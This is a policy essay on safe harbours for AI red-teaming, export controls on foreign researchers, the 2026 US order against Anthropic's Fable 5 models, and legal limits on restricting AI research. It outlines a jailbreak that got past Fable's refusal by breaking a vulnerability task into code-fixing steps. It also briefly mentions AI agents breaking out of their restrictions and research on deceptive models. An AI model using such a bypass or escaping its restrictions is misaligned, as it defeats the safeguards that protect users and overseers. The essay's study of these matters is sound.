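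*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the research that finds flaws in their models, including jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and it could also sue her.

Two US statutes add to researchers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access allowed. Applying this to a cleverly worded prompt is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a company sue someone who bypasses technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Some violations of either statute can also lead to criminal charges.

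Account suspensions are the more immediate threat. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

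Some researchers respond to this risk by choosing safer subjects or showing their results only to close contacts. Much of the testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama, and researchers could run Llama on their own machines without an account that they might lose. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did such work, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred entirely.

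### The safe harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms of service that forbid the research, treat the work as authorised under the computer-misuse statute, and make no claim under the DMCA. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

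In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it, and delete every copy.

The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. The approving organisation would be responsible for misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, a company could keep its ordinary filters and offer an independent appeal to researchers whose accounts it has suspended.

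Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what people did, judged afterwards, so criminals could not gain it just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would have no protection. Judging conduct afterwards works well in court, but it works less well for decisions about suspending accounts, because a company that waits to see what a user does with instructions for a weapon has waited too long. Advance approval or a short suspension would handle the worst cases better than a promise never to block anyone.

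Companies already run programmes for outside researchers, but these let a company choose its own critics, and some never told applicants that they had been rejected. Letting partners such as universities approve researchers only partly solves this, since a company could pick a few friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers, to help choose the partners.

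Another weakness is that Meta and Anthropic, which had safe harbours for security research, kept the sole right to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. A company has a reason to withdraw protection from a researcher who embarrasses it, just when that researcher most needs it. The proposal would take the decision about good faith away from the company. But it could not protect anyone from prosecution, which only governments can do, and in some places asking a model for certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

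### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find jailbreaks that worked across many subjects. Such programmes are a form of vetted access and are useful to the researchers the company invites.

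US authorities have done less. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a DMCA exemption for research on generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. That is a good reason to cover contracts and accounts in the same clause as copyright.

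*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for a safe harbour for outside evaluators, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. The state's legislators cite the report in SB 53, which they passed three months later, but the law doesn't contain a safe harbour.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no public-interest defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for people who find and report security flaws. The wording of that defence would matter for AI, because it is not obvious that someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb has found a security flaw.

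### A specimen clause

The following clause combines an exemption from an AI safety law with protection for outside testers:

> (1) This Act does not forbid anyone, whoever employs them, to study, test or alter an AI model in order to find, understand or reduce harm from AI, but it does not permit them to train a new model above the Act's computing threshold. (2) The person must record the purpose and method before starting, secure any dangerous model or output, and promptly report serious flaws to the developer or the regulator. (3) A model loses this protection when anyone uses it in a product or for ordinary work, or when publishing it gives the public a dangerous ability they did not already have. Research on a released model remains protected. (4) A developer may not sue a person or close an account over work that meets clauses 1 and 2, but may suspend an account for up to ten days while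 an independent reviewer decides. (5) Such work on a model open to the public is authorised access under computer-misuse law and does not breach the law on bypassing copyright protection. This does not permit access to other people's data or the developer's internal systems.

Paragraph 1 covers independent researchers, nonprofits and company safety teams as well as universities. The computing limit prevents a company from building a system the Act restricts by describing the work as research. A safety team that needs a new model above the limit would have to apply for permission, and these applications should be reviewed case by case.

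The written record in paragraph 2, which can be a page long, lets an official check whether the work meets the tests for safety research. It also makes it harder to relabel an accident as an experiment. Researchers may report to the regulator because the developer could be hostile to them or be their employer.

Paragraph 3 follows the EU in ending the exemption when a model goes into use, but still protects people who study the model afterwards. It also allows the student with the small lying model to post it online for others to check.

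The ten days in paragraph 4 are a compromise. A company can interrupt what looks like an attack, and a researcher loses some time rather than her account. A levy on large developers would be the simplest way to pay the reviewer.

In the United States, only Congress could enact all of paragraph 5, because states can't change federal computer-misuse or copyright law. A state could adopt the other four paragraphs, and a company could already promise most of paragraphs 4 and 5 in its terms of service.

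## Export controls and foreign researchers

A researcher who is exempt from an AI safety law may still be barred from working with foreign colleagues. In the United States, that depends on export controls, which limit what people may send to other countries and what they may show to foreign nationals inside the country. Most academic safety research is not subject to these controls because the researchers intend to publish it. The controls do apply to the models they study, and in June 2026 the government used export law to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of those models.

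### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology" with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item, which can include an engineer's explanation of how a machine works.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts both sending something out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as exports. The second kind is called a *deemed export*. If a professor in Boston shows a controlled design to a visiting student from India, she has exported it to India.

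US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Everyone else counts as a national of the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, someone who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

A university lawyer can work through four questions:

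1. Has somebody already published the information? If so, the regulations don't apply, except to some encryption software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also lets authors send unpublished manuscripts to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers.
2. Did the information come from *fundamental research*, and do the researchers intend to publish it? If so, the regulations don't apply.
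3. If neither exclusion applies, will a foreign person receive it?
4. If so, does that person need a licence? This depends on the technology, the person's nationality and employer, and the intended use. Most technology needs no licence for most countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The definition doesn't mention universities, so a company's safety team can also rely on it for work the team plans to publish. A student who trains a small model to lie and plans to post it online can therefore discuss her results with a co-author in Beijing.

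The exclusion covers only results. Brookhaven National Laboratory warns its staff that the equipment, software and technology they use to produce those results may still need a licence. For a safety researcher, that includes chips and any model whose owner is under an export order.

### How a lab loses the exclusion

Labs most often lose the exclusion by letting a sponsor decide what they may publish. A sponsor can briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, without affecting the exclusion. If the sponsor can block the paper for any other reason, the results no longer count as intended for publication. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that they also lose the exclusion if they agree to restrict who may join the team based on citizenship.

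Suppose an American professor, a French postdoc and a Chinese student study deception in a company's unreleased model, and the contract lets the company veto their paper. If the professor explains an unpublished method to the other two, she may be making deemed exports to France and China. She probably needs no licence for either export today, since little safety research involves listed technology. But the university has to check, and a new listing could make a licence necessary halfway through the project. If the company gives up its veto, the results qualify as fundamental research again.

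The rule also penalises caution, because any results that researchers decide to keep restricted come under the regulations. An evaluator who retrains a model to draw out dangerous abilities loses the exclusion for the altered copy by locking it away, but would keep it by posting the copy online. Policymakers who want researchers to secure dangerous material should let them withhold it for safety reasons without needing licences for members of their own team.

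### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The exclusion dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science, and some wanted tighter control of open research. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), reports that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but very little of it from universities or open publication. The panel worried more about the know-how a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time.

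The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met four conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
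- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research might meet all four conditions without justifying classification, the formal system of government secrecy. For these grey areas, the panel would let the government bar nationals of designated countries from projects it paid for. Officials could also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but could not require them. The panel recommended against using export rules for grey areas in government-funded university research.

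President Reagan adopted a simpler policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, dated 21 September 1985. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985). The government is supposed to classify the work if national security requires control, and otherwise leave it open.

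This principle is good for researchers because they can find out whether a project is classified before they start. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive also allows restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for, and export law is based on statutes.

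NSDD-189 is also less useful for AI than it was for physics. The government generally classifies information it owns, pays for or controls, while private companies pay for most frontier AI research. Officials worried about a company's model have to find another legal tool.

### Pressure to narrow the exclusion

The exclusion is still law, but the government has been adding conditions around it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the change to a January 2021 presidential memorandum directing agencies to "discourage research misappropriation" while keeping research open. The Biden administration then issued guidance requiring universities with federal funding to have security programmes. The National Science Foundation has since placed restrictions on grants to people in certain foreign talent-recruitment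 schemes.

Some members of Congress want to go further. House committees argued in reports from 2024 and 2025 that partnerships with American universities have helped China's military. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research with any Chinese university that does defence-related work. Congress dropped another proposal, which would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign organisations.

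Funding conditions don't change the export rule, but they can make it apply. If a grant bars Chinese nationals from the team, the results don't count as fundamental research until the team has satisfied the government's controls and is free to publish. Until then, a German colleague may also need a licence, even though the grant doesn't bar Germans.

The Corson panel's finding that universities leaked little is more than forty years old, so drafters shouldn't rely on it too heavily. AI clearly meets the panel's first condition, since a method can go from a paper to a product within months. But AI often fails the last condition, because Chinese laboratories publish strong models of their own. A rule that applied all four conditions to each line of work would leave most safety research open.

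### The order on Fable 5

The government's most dramatic use of export law on AI did not involve universities. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

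The next day at 1 p.m., the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

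#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

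The order has a reasonable argument behind it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had decided the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily remove Fable's safeguards, the public would effectively have that version.

#### The dispute over the Amazon report

Anthropic replied that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. It thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over them would halt new releases across the industry. It supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

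Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked three Claude models to review code for security problems. Some of the code had known flaws, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the results into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence.

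Her account is a little milder than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while rivals kept advancing. If the government was going to regulate models, they wanted it to use scientific evaluations, make rules democratically, enforce them fairly with time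 to fix problems, and restrict models no more than safety required.

On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the danger. The eight-model test is strong evidence that this jailbreak added almost no risk, though it doesn't show that nobody could have extended the jailbreak to something worse. The best evidence on that question is the testing before launch, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The government has published nothing that contradicts this. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but that no interagency review had taken place.

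#### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a new licence requirement on one company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners.

A larger problem is that somebody who chats with a model never receives its weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Weights fit export law best. A dangerous answer might count as technology if it contained information needed for a controlled item. Ordinary use fits worst, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American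 software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. This exemption weakens a reply Commerce could make, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (*distillation*).

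#### The return of the models

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and this permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under the order. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

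It came back with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. Anthropic says this blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix the government wanted therefore made the tool slightly worse for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted.

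The shutdown also interrupted safety work. Read literally, the order barred British government evaluators from testing Fable's safeguards and any foreign engineers at Anthropic from helping to repair them. The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped a foreign student studying Fable, because it protects her results but not her access to the model.

### What a narrower order could have said

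The right scope depends on which danger the government had in mind.

| Scope of the order | Danger it fits | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Any use by a foreign national (12 June) | Hard to match to one | Everyone, since Anthropic couldn't check nationality |
| Model weights only | Theft or transfer of the model itself | Foreign staff who handle the weights |
| Users located in listed countries | Use by particular rival governments | Few people, since Anthropic already blocked China |
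| Requests that resemble the jailbreak | A bypass that anyone could use | Some programmers and defenders |
| Everyone except approved organisations | A severe flaw that nobody can fix quickly | The general public |

Officials said they were worried about a bypass, but nationality was the wrong criterion because a bypass works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, thinks the administration really wanted to block everyone, including Americans. If so, an open order to suspend the model would have been more honest and would have let Anthropic's foreign staff work on the repair.

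The government could instead have asked Anthropic to send all requests about software security to an older model until the new classifier was ready. Defenders would have lost Fable's help for about two weeks, but biologists, translators and most alignment researchers would have been unaffected. If officials were also worried about a particular country, they could have restricted access by location. Some people would have disguised their location to avoid the restriction, but a company can apply it without checking the passports of hundreds of millions of users.

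Whatever its scope, the order should have named the ability the government feared and given Anthropic the evidence. It should have exempted the company's own staff, allied governments' evaluators and vetted defenders. It also needed a test for lifting the restriction and an expiry date, perhaps 14 days away, that the government could extend only by publishing its reasons. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this information. Their questions included whether other public models had the same ability and what criteria the department would use to restore access.

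Anthropic has proposed a scale that could help decide when such an order is justified. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Since a company has an interest in low scores, somebody else should assign them.

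Export law is poorly suited to restricting AI capabilities, because it governs foreign access to technology and gives the Commerce Department no obvious power to make a company change a product for American users. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States has no proportionate remedies for a flaw in a frontier model. Congress would have to create them.

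### Encryption in the 1990s

Swire compares the Fable order with the American rules on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the government treated most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

Companies could easily export software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers. In 1997 a student at Berkeley did it in three and a half hours.

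The rules cost American companies sales, because foreign competitors could offer stronger products. They left customers abroad, including people doing business with Americans, with weak protection. They also led to absurd results. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages into a computer in Europe.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls in 1996, and in 2000 his administration let companies export most consumer products, with keys of any length, after a review. By then strong encryption was widely available abroad, online shopping depended on it, and software companies had lobbied hard for the change. Civil-liberties groups were also challenging the rules in court. The old rules were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers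 found that many websites accepted export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

The encryption export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which had some value to US intelligence agencies. But a weakness built in for foreigners also exposed Americans who communicated with them. Bad software security at a European bank would likewise expose Americans who deal with the bank.

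Nobody could recall a browser's encryption software once people had copied it, but Anthropic switched off its models, including Fable, within hours. A control on a hosted model can therefore work, at least until somebody else offers an equally good model. This makes such controls more useful in an emergency. It also makes it more tempting to impose them when there is no emergency.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Like the encryption rules, this change restricted defenders by accident. Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the text, says the wording was so broad that it covered people who report software flaws or respond to attacks. She and her colleagues spent years winning exemptions for this work. Exempting defensive activities is also a better approach for AI than restricting people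 by nationality.

### Safety research with rivals

Governments that compete over AI still share an interest in preventing accidents and loss of control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint work on a topic might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that mechanisms for verifying what others are doing with AI and shared safety protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

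The same three risks can be used to judge other topics. A joint study of lie detectors on small open-weight models seems safe, because both sides already have the models and neither learns much about the other's best systems. Interpretability research on a frontier model is riskier, because it may expose the model's design. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are riskier still, because the questions can reveal what a government fears and where its defences are weak. Rivals could still compare methods for designing good tests while keeping the questions secret.

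The Corson panel faced a similar problem with Soviet exchanges. It suggested reserving part of one exchange programme for fields in which the two countries were about equal, and excluding militarily sensitive subjects by formal agreement. Its worry about know-how still applies, because hosting an engineer from a Shanghai laboratory at a frontier company for a year gives away much more than writing a paper with that laboratory.

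Rules based on nationality do the most damage to research on verification, although it is one of the safest subjects. Suppose American researchers build a device that reports how a data centre is using its chips. Chinese engineers won't trust it unless they can inspect the code for hidden functions. If the Americans develop it openly and intend to publish the code, the fundamental research exclusion lets both teams work on it from the start. If a sponsor insists on secrecy, an American may need a licence to show the Chinese engineers the code.

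Nationality rules also divide teams within one country. Under the June order, a Chinese citizen with a US green card could legally have used Fable, while a British student on the same team could not. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more capable. Many of those evaluators are not American. A government that wants their help could license them by project, after checking their employer, security and planned work. It could then refuse an applicant for a stated reason without excluding everyone of the same nationality.

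## What law and experience say about restricting publication

Governments face stronger legal limits on restricting the publication of AI research than on controlling chips. In the United States, the main limit is the First Amendment. Officials there have still restricted some scientific work since the 1940s, and four precedents show how much ordinary research such restrictions disrupt.

### Prior restraint

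A *prior restraint* is a government order that forbids speech before anyone publishes it. US courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. To get such an order on national security grounds, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government needed a court order because classifying the papers did not by itself stop the newspapers from printing them.

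Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this law to AI. They conclude that if the government classified AI research and enforced the secrecy, it would impose a classic prior restraint, which courts hardly ever allow. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one. They reached these conclusions even though they want dangerous AI restricted and Scher helped write MIRI's draft treaty.

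A government lawyer now has more evidence of harm from AI than in 2025, including the OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions in July 2026, but would still have to connect that harm to a particular paper. Any harm from a paper on a cheaper way to train models would come through years of other people's work, so it would be neither direct nor immediate. A working recipe for a pandemic virus might pass the test of direct and immediate harm. The draft treaty's ban on publishing certain AI research would mostly fail it, and a treaty can't override the First Amendment.

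Courts are more tolerant of licensing. Mark and Scher use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a developer would need permission to train or release a model. If courts treated models as speech, this requirement would be an administrative prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, the developer can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

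How closely a judge examines the rule also depends on its target. A test for scheming or power-seeking concerns what a model does, so the government might only have to show an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A test for bioweapon instructions concerns what the model writes, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this stricter standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let it stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They expect some judges to find loss of control of AI too abstract by comparison.

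### Source code and model weights

The best-known dispute over whether code is speech came from the encryption export rules of the 1990s. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read), and later in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. It said the paper was exempt only after he sued. Under later versions of the rules, "export" included posting code on the internet where foreigners could download it.

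In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing system for exporting encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and noted that other scientists could test a cryptographer's idea by running the code. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence, but no deadline once they referred the application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Some cryptographers had already begun to censor themselves. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, which most people wanted for what it did.

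The ruling has little force as precedent. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government announced looser rules before the rehearing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Mark and Scher also cite a 2000 ruling by another appeals court, which held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should consider what the code can do.

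Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run AI models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which computers run, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. But the court expressly gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any.

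The conclusion about weights may still be right, but less authority supports it than Mark and Scher suggest. Safety researchers can also reply that they share weights so that others can check their results, as Cooney and colleagues did with other groups' deceptive models. The Ninth Circuit valued source code partly because it made that kind of checking possible. Courts will probably protect a paper more readily than a file of weights, but a drafter shouldn't assume that weights have no protection.

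### Agencies, deadlines and hearings

Mark and Scher think no federal agency now has the power to classify AI research or license models. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. A president could try to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, which classifying a paper would not do.

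Rulemaking is also slow. White House review of a significant new rule can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days or more, and a second review up to 90 days, on top of the time it takes to write the rule. An agency needs separate approval to send the same questions to ten or more companies, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from all these requirements.

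Skipping public comment would remove a protection that safety researchers need. Public comment lets a university tell the agency that the agency's definition of dangerous research covers a student's experiment. Congress could instead shorten the comment period to two weeks, or let an urgent rule take effect immediately and expire unless the agency takes comments within a few months.

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which here means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. An AI company could claim the same right before losing a licence for a model. In an emergency the government may act first and hold the hearing later, as it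 does when it seizes diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend that licences expire unless renewed, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement, and that the statute define exactly when the entitlement begins.

They think a classification law could survive a court challenge if it avoided blanket bans and covered only findings that pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Such a law would leave out most of what the draft treaty would restrict.

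### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The law's category of *Restricted Data* covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy. This data stays secret indefinitely unless officials declassify it. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) explained that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that industry could build nuclear power plants, and officials have since declassified a good deal.

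In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Only five countries had the bomb at the time. Morland said that all his sources were unclassified. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he conceded that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war.

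The injunction failed within months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. While the injunction was in force, the magazine asked Warren to lift it because the information was public. The defendants were not allowed to read his answer, which was classified. The government gave up after another newspaper printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that explained the secret. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, by the count in *The H-Bomb Case*.

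The effect on science is hard to measure. The category was broad enough to hold back civilian nuclear power until Congress changed it, but a physicist could usually tell whether she was working on a bomb. Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no other group is publicly known to have one, but the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains this more than secrecy does.

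### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor applying for a patent to keep the invention secret if a defence agency's head thinks that disclosing it "would be detrimental to the national security". The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks* reports a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025), so even in 2024 only about one in 1,700 led to an order. Few of the orders fall on private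 inventors, with 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

Secrecy orders on patent applications often outlive their purpose. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes a radar-absorbing tile that the Air Force declassified in 1970 but whose patent application stayed under a secrecy order until 1975. The report found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and that inventors, who have a right to compensation, had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* reports that the Patent Office had no record of a later patent on any invention released from secrecy that year.

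The Act does little damage to science, mainly because a researcher who publishes without applying for a patent is not subject to it. But applicants can be badly surprised, as George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was in 1978 when he received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone except federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reasons or end date, and the government withdrew it after public protests.

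### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Davida's order was part of a wider quarrel between academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that presenting papers on encryption might break arms-export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how the two sides reached a truce. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer rejected compulsory review and instead proposed that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal.

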